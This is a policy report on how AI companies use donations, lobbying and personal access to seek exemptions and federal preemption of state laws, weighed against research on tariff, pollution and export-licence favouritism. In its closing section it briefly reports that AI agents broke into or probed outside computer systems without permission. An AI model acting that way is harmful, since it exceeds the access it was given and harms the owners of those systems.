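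Several companies gave directly to causes close to Trump. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave at least $1 million for his January 2025 inauguration, and Altman gave $1 million of his own. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the ballroom that Trump is building in place of the White House's East Wing. Alphabet agreed in September 2025 to put $22 million towards the ballroom to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over YouTube's suspension of his account.

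Tech Oversight says that technology companies provided most of the ballroom's funding and that the administration later dropped federal investigations into them. This sequence is consistent with the favouritism critics fear, but the administration might have dropped the cases anyway, as new administrations often do with cases they inherit. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison with companies that faced similar investigations and gave nothing.

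A ballroom pledge, like the gift to a presidential library in Goodwin's example, can win favour without anyone tying it to a decision. Companies also court the president in person. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes a strategy of record spending, White House visits and frequent flattery. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attended a White House luncheon with other technology leaders on 29 September 2026.

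### Moves between companies and government

Several officials who shape federal AI policy came from the industry. Besides Kratsios, they include Sriram Krishnan, who left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. The firm's two founders have given more to Leading the Future than any other known donors except the Brockmans. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

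People also move from government to AI companies. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Fortune described the appointment as part of a shift of resources towards defence. In January 2026 Meta appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, as its president and vice chairman.

Such appointments have ordinary explanations. An AI developer that sells to the military needs someone who knows how the military buys things, and a White House office that deals with AI needs people who understand it. None of these moves is evidence of a bargain. They matter more for the influence that comes with access, since people are more likely to return a former colleague's call. They also show officials what kind of job they might get after leaving government.

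### What firms ask for

Large developers most often ask for preemption, meaning a federal law that would block state AI laws. Tech Oversight, which opposes preemption, says Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies pushing for it. Some of the companies have said much the same themselves.

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government should get relief from state rules. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state rules, and argued that developers should not be responsible for every misuse of their models by others. Anthropic focused on national security, asking the government to test powerful models for dangerous abilities and to tighten controls on chip exports.

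OpenAI's proposal is the most like a waiver, because only companies that joined the scheme would get relief. But the terms would be the same for all of them, and nobody would decide which companies deserved relief. In return, officials would get early access to the models, which is useful to the public.

In September 2025 OSTP asked a narrower question about which federal rules hold AI back. Those rules mainly bind companies that use AI in regulated markets, and business associations have asked for specific changes. The US Chamber of Commerce made a proposal on explaining credit refusals, and Business Roundtable made one on the Federal Reserve's model guidance. Each would help every lender or bank without a waiver for any single company.

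The large companies have said less about waivers themselves. The clearest statements of support are Meta's praise for the "broad scope" of Cruz's plan and Microsoft's guarded welcome. Neither company named a rule it wanted to be exempt from. No federal waiver programme for AI exists, so the lack of individual requests does not show how many companies would apply if Congress created one.

In much of their other lobbying, AI companies ask for power grid connections for their data centres, permission to train models on copyrighted work, and government contracts. They also lobbied for years for the research tax breaks that Republicans included in their 2025 budget. None of these requests is for an exemption from safety laws, so not all the money described in this section was spent on avoiding those laws.

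### Where companies oppose one another

AI companies disagree about state laws, safety standards and exports. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is too strong, given Anthropic's $40 million for Public First.

| Issue | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed | OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead |
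| A national rulebook | Leading the Future wants light rules that override state laws | Public First wants stronger safeguards |
| Selling advanced chips to China | Nvidia wants fewer restrictions | Anthropic wants tighter ones |
| Training on copyrighted work | OpenAI and Google want broad permission | Publishers, studios and other copyright owners want consent or payment |

Some of Anthropic's critics think it supports regulation to hold back competitors. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat who studies technology policy, told the New York Post. The three state laws give this charge limited support, because their heaviest duties apply to Anthropic and its main rivals but not to most start-ups, which fall below the revenue threshold. Anthropic might still gain if it can comply more cheaply than those rivals, but it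 would have to meet the same deadlines and face the same fines.

The dispute over chips is easier to explain by commercial interest. Nvidia earns money from each chip it sells, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that want to buy them. Anthropic also argues that the chips would help a rival government build dangerous systems. A company's financial interest and its sincere view of the public interest can favor the same policy, and readers cannot tell from its lobbying record which one motivated it.

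Opposition among companies limits how much influence any one of them can buy. An official who relaxed a rule for OpenAI might hear objections from Anthropic, which has the money and expertise to argue its case well. This check is weakest when no rival has a stake in the decision. For example, other AI companies would have little reason to oppose a waiver that freed one lender from explaining its decisions, and the borrowers affected have no lobby of comparable size.

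### What disclosure leaves out

Lobbying reports filed with the U.S. Senate give only a good-faith estimate of spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. OpenAI's report for one fourth quarter, which the news organisation NOTUS published, names four people who lobbied on an issue, but such reports don't show whether the lobbyists wanted a bill to pass.

Federal reports also omit most spending on advertising, research and public relations, as well as lobbying of state governments, which keep their own registers. Companies can also work through trade associations, whose reports do not show what each member wanted. A complete account of the campaigns over SB 53 and the RAISE Act would need state records from California and New York as well as the federal ones.

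Gifts to the ballroom are even harder to trace. The money goes through a nonprofit, and the White House published a list of donors in October 2025 without saying how much each had given. Election committees can also make their spending hard to trace. Sledge reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

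The largest gap in lobbying disclosures may be conversations between chief executives and the president. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, employees generally count as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying, which few chief executives do. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent months in 2025 urging Trump to let the company sell its H200 chips to China, and in December the administration agreed to allow sales to approved customers. When Huang resigned in November 2026 after a scandal, Trump personally pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and they did. In the second quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending less than two-thirds as much on lobbying as Anthropic did.

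## Does political money win exemptions when officials grant them one by one?

Nvidia has spent modestly on lobbying, which suggests that spending totals are a poor guide to influence. A better test is to compare donors with similar applicants that gave nothing. There are no federal AI waivers to study, so the closest evidence comes from the tariff exemptions that officials granted for Chinese goods during Trump's first term.

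### The tariff exemptions of 2018 to 2020

In July 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative, part of the Executive Office of the President, began imposing tariffs that eventually covered about $550 billion of Chinese imports a year, at an average rate of about 20 percent. An importer could ask the office to exempt a product. The office said it would consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether buyers could get a substitute outside China, and whether the product mattered to China's industrial strategy. No other agency took part in the decisions, and outside oversight was weak. A successful request exempted every importer of that product for a year.

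The office received 52,747 requests. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched these requests to records of political spending. They kept only those from publicly traded companies with complete data, which left 7,015 (13 percent). The office had approved 1,022 of these (14.6 percent).

The study measured a company's political ties mainly by what its PAC gave to candidates of each party and what the company spent on lobbying. Both figures came from the 2016 election cycle, at least two years before the tariffs. Share prices fell when the government announced the tariffs, which suggests that investors had not expected them. Companies are therefore unlikely to have spent the money to win exemptions. Large companies give more than small ones, so the study divided each figure by the company's total assets.

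It then used a probit model, a standard method for estimating how several factors affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model held constant a company's size, profitability, research spending, capital spending and industry, the type of product, and the round of tariffs. A fuller version added the office's own criteria and produced the estimates below. The dollar amounts are this report's calculations for a company with the sample's median assets, about $8.75 billion.

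| Difference between two otherwise similar applications | Amount for a median company | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more given to Republicans | About $52,000 | Up 3.94 percentage points |
| One standard deviation more given to Democrats | About $15,000 | Down 3.40 points |
| One standard deviation more spent on lobbying | About $90,000 | Up 2.15 points |
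| A substitute is available outside China | | Down 3.3 points |
| The product is finished goods, not a part | | Down 1.7 points |

A standard deviation measures how widely companies differ. Most applications came from companies that had no PAC or whose PACs had given nothing, so a difference of one standard deviation is large for this sample. It would raise a Republican donor's chance from the average of 14.6 percent to about 18.5 percent and lower a Democratic donor's from the same average to about 11.2 percent.

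The donations were far smaller than the value of an exemption. Approval raised a company's share price by about 0.55 percent over five days, worth about $51 million to the median company. If the donations caused the difference in approval rates, giving Republicans $52,000 raised the expected value of a single application by about $2 million.

The effect on the whole programme was smaller. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without political spending the office would have approved about 928 of the applications instead of 1,022. The difference of about 94 is a net figure, because some rejected applications would have succeeded if the company had given less to Democrats.

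### Exchange or information?

Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents, which they call a quid pro quo. Lobbying can also help a company innocently, since its lobbyists might tell officials something true and useful, such as that no factory outside China makes a certain part. Fotak and colleagues argue that this cannot explain why giving to Democrats hurt a company's chances, because a donation to the other party has no bearing on whether a substitute exists.

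The data don't support that label, because the study has no evidence of a bargain over any application and the donations came years before the requests. The pattern looks more like favouritism towards donors than bribery. Officials might also have had less information about companies that supported the other party. A company that gave mainly to Democrats probably knew fewer people in a Republican administration, and may have struggled to get a hearing for a good case.

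Companies that lean Republican may also differ from others in ways unrelated to money. To account for this, the study dropped applicants from solidly Republican states, in case the administration was shielding places that China had hit with its own tariffs. In other tests, it dropped the industries that give most to Republicans, or adjusted for senators' votes on trade and companies' exposure to political risk and number of employees. The results for donations held in every test, but the result for lobbying was weaker and lost statistical significance when the study compared companies within the same state.

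The closest comparison was between companies that applied for exemptions under the same product code and received different answers. Donations again predicted which companies succeeded. But the donations were not randomly assigned, and the applications were all made between August 2018 and January 2020, under one president, so they can't be used to check whether donors lost their advantage under the next one.

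Companies did better if they hired lobbyists who worked for the Trump administration, whether before or afterwards, but companies that had given to Trump's first inauguration did no better than others. The finding on inauguration gifts deserves some weight because critics of AI companies often cite such gifts, though those made in 2017 may be a poor guide to how officials treat donors in a second term.

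The study also reports that the office's stated criteria mattered, as they should have, but its largest estimate is hard to believe. It reports that products on a published list of China's strategic priorities were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval, and explains that officials almost never approved them. Yet in its summary figures, 62 percent of approved applications were for products on that list, compared with 35 percent of rejected ones. Those figures imply that officials approved about 23 percent of listed products and 9 percent of the rest. A regression can reverse a raw pattern by comparing similar cases, but a 23 percent approval rate is not "almost never". The claim that the stated criteria mattered most depends on this estimate, but the results for donations do not, because they also appear in the version of the model that leaves the list out.

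The same administration ran a second exemption programme, for the steel and aluminium tariffs it imposed in March 2018. The Commerce Department handled the requests, anyone could post an objection, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 requests and found that neither donations nor lobbying predicted the outcome. The department approved about 89 percent of them. The two programmes also differed in the goods covered, the agency in charge and the approval rate, so oversight may not fully explain the difference in results. But the comparison rules out the possibility that this administration sold every exemption it controlled.

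### How far tariffs resemble safety rules

Like the SANDBOX Act, the tariff programme had companies apply one at a time, gave the final decision to an office close to the president, and set criteria loose enough to justify either approval or denial.

Other differences make the comparison less exact. The Trade Representative's office had tens of thousands of requests, which may have tempted officials to favour companies they recognised. The OSTP Director would probably see far fewer, would hear only cases that an agency had refused or ignored, and would have to answer the agency's objections in writing. Officials may also fear being blamed for a bad safety waiver because it can injure people, whereas a bad tariff exemption costs the Treasury money and may hurt a domestic competitor.

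On the other hand, a waiver could be more worth lobbying for than a tariff exemption, which importers shared, because a company's rivals would not automatically get the same waiver.

Research on pollution enforcement comes closer to safety. In *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2021) asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act more leniently against companies when politicians they had supported won office. Because companies choose whom to support, the researchers looked only at congressional elections between 1980 and 2010 decided by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so a company whose candidates narrowly won should otherwise resemble one whose candidates narrowly lost.

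The EPA investigated both groups equally often, and their emissions did not differ. But the companies whose candidates had won later received fewer and smaller penalties. When a company's share of winning candidates was one standard deviation higher, its total penalties were about 4.4 percent lower. That percentage is rough, because most companies paid no penalty in a typical year. The effect was stronger when the winners held powerful positions in Congress, and when the company was important to them, for example because its headquarters was in their state.

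This study has a more convincing design than the tariff study, and it concerns rules that protect health. But the effect is modest, and it came through members of Congress who had some influence over the agency's budget and its officials' careers. The study also concerns leniency after a violation, which is closer to non-enforcement than to a waiver. Heitz and colleagues suggest that Congress could reduce the favouritism by giving the agency less discretion or longer-term funding.

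### Clean air exemptions by email

In 2025 the Trump administration began granting exemptions from health rules directly. The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt a plant from limits on hazardous pollutants for up to two years if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. No president had used the power before. In March 2025 the EPA set up an email address for exemption requests and gave companies until the end of the month to submit them.

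The news organisation ProPublica obtained at least 3,000 pages of the emails and published an investigation in May 2026. By then the president had exempted more than 180 plants, mostly coal-fired power stations and facilities that sterilise medical equipment. More than 70 of the plants had faced formal EPA enforcement in the previous five years. According to a later ProPublica count, the total had reached about 200 by mid-July. That month the president exempted more petrochemical plants, days before they had to begin complying with some of the rules (Environmental Integrity Project, *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities*, 2026).

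The EPA told ProPublica that it had "played no role" in the decisions and had only forwarded the requests to the White House. Nobody seems to have checked some of the exemptions carefully. One presidential proclamation listed a Louisiana plant as being in Alabama and exempted another plant that may not exist.

The White House replied that the rules required technology that did not exist and would have forced critical industries to close. That may be true of some plants, but several utilities had said publicly that they were already installing the equipment. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that has sued over the exemptions, obtained the coal plants' requests. It reports in *Trump Administration Handed Out Sweeping Free Passes to Pollute* (2026) that every coal plant that asked for relief from any part of the 2024 mercury standards was exempted from all of them for the full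 two years. Some had asked for less time, and others applied only after they saw the first group succeed.

None of those coal plants was refused an exemption when it applied, so donations cannot explain which applicants won, and an official can sell exemptions only if he or she is willing to refuse them. No one appears to have published a comparison of donations by the owners of exempted plants and the owners of other plants. The available evidence shows that a White House can exempt companies from health rules without consulting experts, but not that it favoured donors among the applicants.

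Money might still have mattered earlier, when the administration decided to offer exemptions. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that Trump had told oil executives they should raise $1 billion for his campaign and promised to reverse environmental rules they disliked. Any favour of that kind went to whole industries, so comparing applicants would not reveal it.

The chemical industry would be a better place to look for favouritism, because some of its plants seem to have been turned away. The Texas Tribune's *Texas power plants and chemical companies benefit as Trump eases pollution rules* (2025) reported that 15 of 79 Texas chemical plants requesting exemptions had received them by August 2025. This seems to conflict with ProPublica's finding that the White House apparently denied few requests. The 79 may include plants that were eligible but made no request, or plants that relied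 on a joint request from two trade associations for about 640 member companies. The administration decided that each company had to make its own request.

The same article reports that Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, met the chief executive of Dow in March 2025 to discuss Biden-era regulations, and met him again in May with other chemical executives. In July Trump exempted three plants belonging to Dow and its subsidiary Union Carbide. Dow said it needed more time to solve technical problems. It is impossible to say whether the meetings helped without knowing which companies asked for meetings and did not get them, or got them and still failed to win exemptions.

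A proper study would also have to consider who applied. Louisville Public Media's *Why two Kentucky utilities sought coal pollution exemption from Trump* (2025) reports that other utilities in the state did not ask for one. If companies with political connections are more likely to apply, they will be over-represented among those granted exemptions even when officials treat every application alike.

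Courts have been slow to check the exemptions. Environmental and community groups filed five lawsuits, and a federal court in Washington combined four of them to settle the legal questions they share. The government argues that the groups lack standing and that the statute gives the president the power he used. In one of the four, a challenge to the exemptions of 40 sterilisation plants, the court had granted no relief, according to *CleanAIRE N.C. v. Trump* (French and Coombe, 2026), a case summary updated in late October. Delay favours the companies, because a two-year exemption can expire before a court rules on it. The legal question now matters less for coal plants, because the EPA repealed the 2024 mercury standards for the whole industry in February 2026.

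### Nvidia's licences to sell to China

Export licences are the best-known individual favour that officials grant to AI companies. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to export advanced chips to China, and the department can decide buyer by buyer. The requirement is a national security control, not a safety rule, but a licence works like a waiver because officials excuse a named company from a restriction that would otherwise stop it.

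In April 2025 the White House restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier limits. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion and that Huang was lobbying Trump to reverse it. The administration relented in July. Nvidia then agreed to pay the government about 15 percent of its revenue from these sales in return for licences, an arrangement Quartz called unprecedented.

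The more powerful H200 followed the same path. Huang discussed export controls with Trump on 3 December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025). Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers (Boak, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, 2025). This time the government's share would be 25 percent.

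Permission did not lead to quick sales. In late February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). In March, Huang told reporters, including one from Tom's Hardware, that the company had licences for several Chinese customers and had restarted production. By May, officials had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, according to a Reuters report cited by The National (2026), and Huang was travelling to China with Trump.

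Huang had clearly sought access, and the timing suggests that it helped. But other explanations are plausible. Officials were negotiating with Beijing over trade throughout this period, and some accepted Huang's argument that China would develop its own chips faster if it could not buy American ones. Trump also said the same terms would apply to Nvidia's rivals AMD and Intel, which makes a personal favour to Huang less likely. And Nvidia did not get all it wanted, since its most advanced chips stayed off limits.

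The money was paid openly and went to the Treasury. A company that pays a quarter of its revenue for a licence is literally buying relief, though it bribes no one. The danger for the public is that the government gains a financial interest in approving exports it had restricted for security reasons. Such a payment would not fit easily into the SANDBOX Act, which has no provision for charging companies for a waiver.

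### Companies that quarrelled with the administration

If officials reward friends and punish opponents, we should see some companies suffer for quarrelling with them. The clearest documented case in AI is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not set limits on military operations.

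On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while that case went ahead.

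A government may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but the judge objected to measures that went well beyond ending a contract. Her ruling concerned Anthropic's statements, not its donations to the super PAC network Public First. The case is therefore good evidence that officials will use their discretion against a company that opposes them, but not that they punish donations. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, after this dispute, but the timing is not enough to show that they were a penalty for it.

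Elon Musk's experience suggests the opposite. Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, spent more than $250 million helping Trump win the 2024 election. They fell out in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. A month later the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, similar in size to those it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Musk's donations may have protected him, or the government may have needed his rockets too much to carry out the threat.

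Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest why a company might donate even if it expected no favor in return. The donation may look like cheap insurance against unfavorable treatment. In the tariff study, the penalty for supporting Democrats was almost as large as the reward for supporting Republicans.

### Why votes in Congress seem harder to buy

Most research on political money has studied Congress, and much of it finds surprisingly little influence. "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?", a 2003 article by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, starts from Tullock's puzzle of why companies don't spend far more on donations if donations buy policy. Defence contractors and people connected with them gave about $13 million in the 2000 election cycle, when the government was spending about $134 billion a year on defence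 procurement.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?", a 2003 paper by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed almost 40 studies of whether PAC donations changed how members of Congress voted. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against the donors' interests. In the paper's own analysis, the apparent effect of money largely disappeared after accounting for a member's party, ideology and constituents. The paper concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity, rather than as an investment.

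Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues reached a similar conclusion about lobbying in their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They chose 98 issues, mostly at random from those that lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about six in ten issues. The side with more money won only slightly more often. One reason was that rich and poor groups were often on the same side, so wealthy lobbies faced wealthy opponents. Another was that blocking a change is much easier than making one.

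These findings can be reconciled with the tariff study if Congress and a single official respond differently to money, and there are good reasons to think they do. A company that wants Congress to repeal a rule must win majorities in two chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, while a company that wants an exemption has to persuade only one office. Party leaders and constituents also watch how members vote on prominent bills, which leaves donors little room to change the outcome, but few people would notice how an official ruled on one of thousands of requests about imported machine parts.

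Congress has also granted tariff relief itself, through bills that suspended the duty on a particular product. Members introduced more than 1,400 of these bills between 1999 and 2006, and passage required unanimous consent. Rodney Ludema, Anna Maria Mayda and Prachi Mishra found that a suspension was less likely to succeed when other companies objected. Fotak and colleagues count this work among the studies that found lobbying had little or no effect on policy. They argue that favours are harder to hand out when many requests are bundled into one bill that needs support from both parties than when the executive branch rules on each company separately.

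The inertia that Baumgartner's group found could work in a company's favour under the SANDBOX Act. When Congress does nothing, a rule stays in force, but if an agency did not respond by the deadline, the Director could presume that it had no objection. The company's opponents would therefore have to act before the deadline.

Individual exemptions may be harder to sell in one respect, because a waiver has a named beneficiary and an official who signed it, whereas a vote in Congress spreads responsibility among hundreds of people. If the product injures someone, reporters will know which company and official to question. That deterrent depends on the public learning about the waiver and connecting it to the harm.

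The evidence is stronger for influence that comes through access, even in Congress. In 2013, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment with a liberal campaign group that was seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices about a bill. They randomly chose whether the group's email described the attendees, who were all donors, as local constituents or as local campaign donors. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when the email called the attendees donors. Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that donors get better access. But the experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's mind, and many of the donors who asked still met only junior staff.

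Companies also appear to value access more than expertise when they hire lobbyists. In their 2014 article "Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?", Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi studied federal lobbying reports from 1999 to 2008. They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians they had donated to. When one of those politicians moved from, say, a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyist became more likely to start working on defence, whereas a specialist would have stayed with health. Lobbyists with many connections also earned a larger premium than subject experts. This is what one would expect if clients were paying for introductions, although well-connected lobbyists may also be better at explaining a client's case to people who trust them.

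Federal agencies seem to listen most to business. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared about 30 rules that agencies issued between 1994 and 2001 with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts, more than half of them from business. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not as other groups wanted. Business comments may have contained better evidence, and most of these rules were too obscure to attract much attention from anyone else. But consumer groups and members of the public could at least read each draft and reply. Under the SANDBOX Act, a borrower or patient might not learn what a company had told the Director until after the waiver took effect.

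## Have AI firms won relief from safety laws so far?

No federal programme yet lets an AI company apply for a waiver, so the record consists mostly of bills that legislatures weakened, delayed or never passed. AI companies asked for many of those outcomes but did not necessarily cause them. Officials may have already wanted the same thing, or other groups may have pushed harder. Lobbying is a more convincing explanation when officials changed course after hearing from companies, when few others wanted the change, and when the final text closely follows a company's request. The companies' failures also matter, because a list of only the bills they defeated would exaggerate their influence.

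### Research on influence over AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Like Carpenter and Moss, they do not count failed lobbying or bad policy that industry had no part in as capture.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger Stigler's theory would suggest.

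In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. By this they meant shaping which problems officials discuss and how they think about them, for example by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race. Thirteen interviews covered direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, but only four covered donations and gifts. One expert pointed to Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates, and said many elected officials had read it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

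The counts in this early study show which channels experts considered important, not which ones worked. The researchers did not contact anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. They also held the interviews before the industry's super PACs began spending, so experts might give donations more weight today.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests part of Wagner's theory of information capture, in which companies supply more technical material than anyone else can absorb. The researchers collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited, then compared commenters, controlling for comment length. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources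 as businesses. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

These results count against the idea that businesses dominate public comments by citing more research. They are weaker evidence on whether companies overwhelm officials, because a company can fill a comment with engineering detail without citing anyone, and the analysis held length constant, which excludes any advantage from writing more. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether the comments changed any rules, since many of the proposals and requests had not led to a rule.

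Other researchers are more confident that regulatory capture has already happened. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, most often efforts to shape public debate or get around existing law. However, this count cannot show what officials would have done without those efforts.

### Preemption: repeated attempts, but no statute

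The largest relief AI companies have sought is a federal law overriding state AI laws. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a forum post that reviews the companies' positions, reports that every leading American developer except Anthropic supported overriding state laws even without an adequate federal standard to replace them.

AI firms came closest in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. By the end of June, its supporters in the Senate had shortened it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated exceptions for laws on children's online safety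 and on the use of people's images and likenesses. Blackburn then backed out and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium, as Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But it was still a real defeat, and much of the opposition came from Republicans. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, celebrated by writing "This is how you take on big tech!" Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued publicly against the moratorium. In December, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up.

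Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A photograph in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) shows Cruz and David Sacks looking on. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. White House staff were also to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would exempt some kinds of state law, including those on child safety.

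Companies that favoured preemption had gained the president's support for it, though Congress had refused it. But the order did not free them from any state law, because a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days later. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January, and Illinois passed its own law that summer. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states, but that would be hard to detect, since there is no record of bills that were never introduced. It is also unclear whether lobbying produced the order. Trump and his advisers had long argued that state laws would slow the United States in its competition with China.

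The next proposal would shield companies from some state laws in exchange for federal duties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call reported that this would end a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

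The draft would still have imposed safety duties on large developers. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with national standards for transparency, audits and whistleblower protection. State attorneys general could still enforce those standards. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks much like those California requires, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, but parts of it would be stricter than most states' rules.

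The draft's critics were more worried about future laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a "federal ceiling", because states could not respond to new dangers in how companies build models. Carson also helps run Public First, the super PAC network that Anthropic funds. The preemption would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, but three years covers several generations of models, so his point is stronger for AI than it would be for most industries.

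A Senate draft seemed to go further in both directions. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would override state AI laws but legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. None of the three state laws gives officials the power to block a release. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

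Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. That fear seems to conflict with a power to block models, but whether the industry would police itself depended largely on who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges".

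OpenAI had good access to the negotiators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Cruz on Capitol Hill on 29 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But by late September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). By early December Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

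### Safety duties that Congress did not impose

Companies have also faced bills that would create new federal duties. In September 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and some company leaders called for more regulation. On 9 September OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

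Trump led the opposition to limiting AI and dismissed efforts to do so as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press report *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Newsday, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House.

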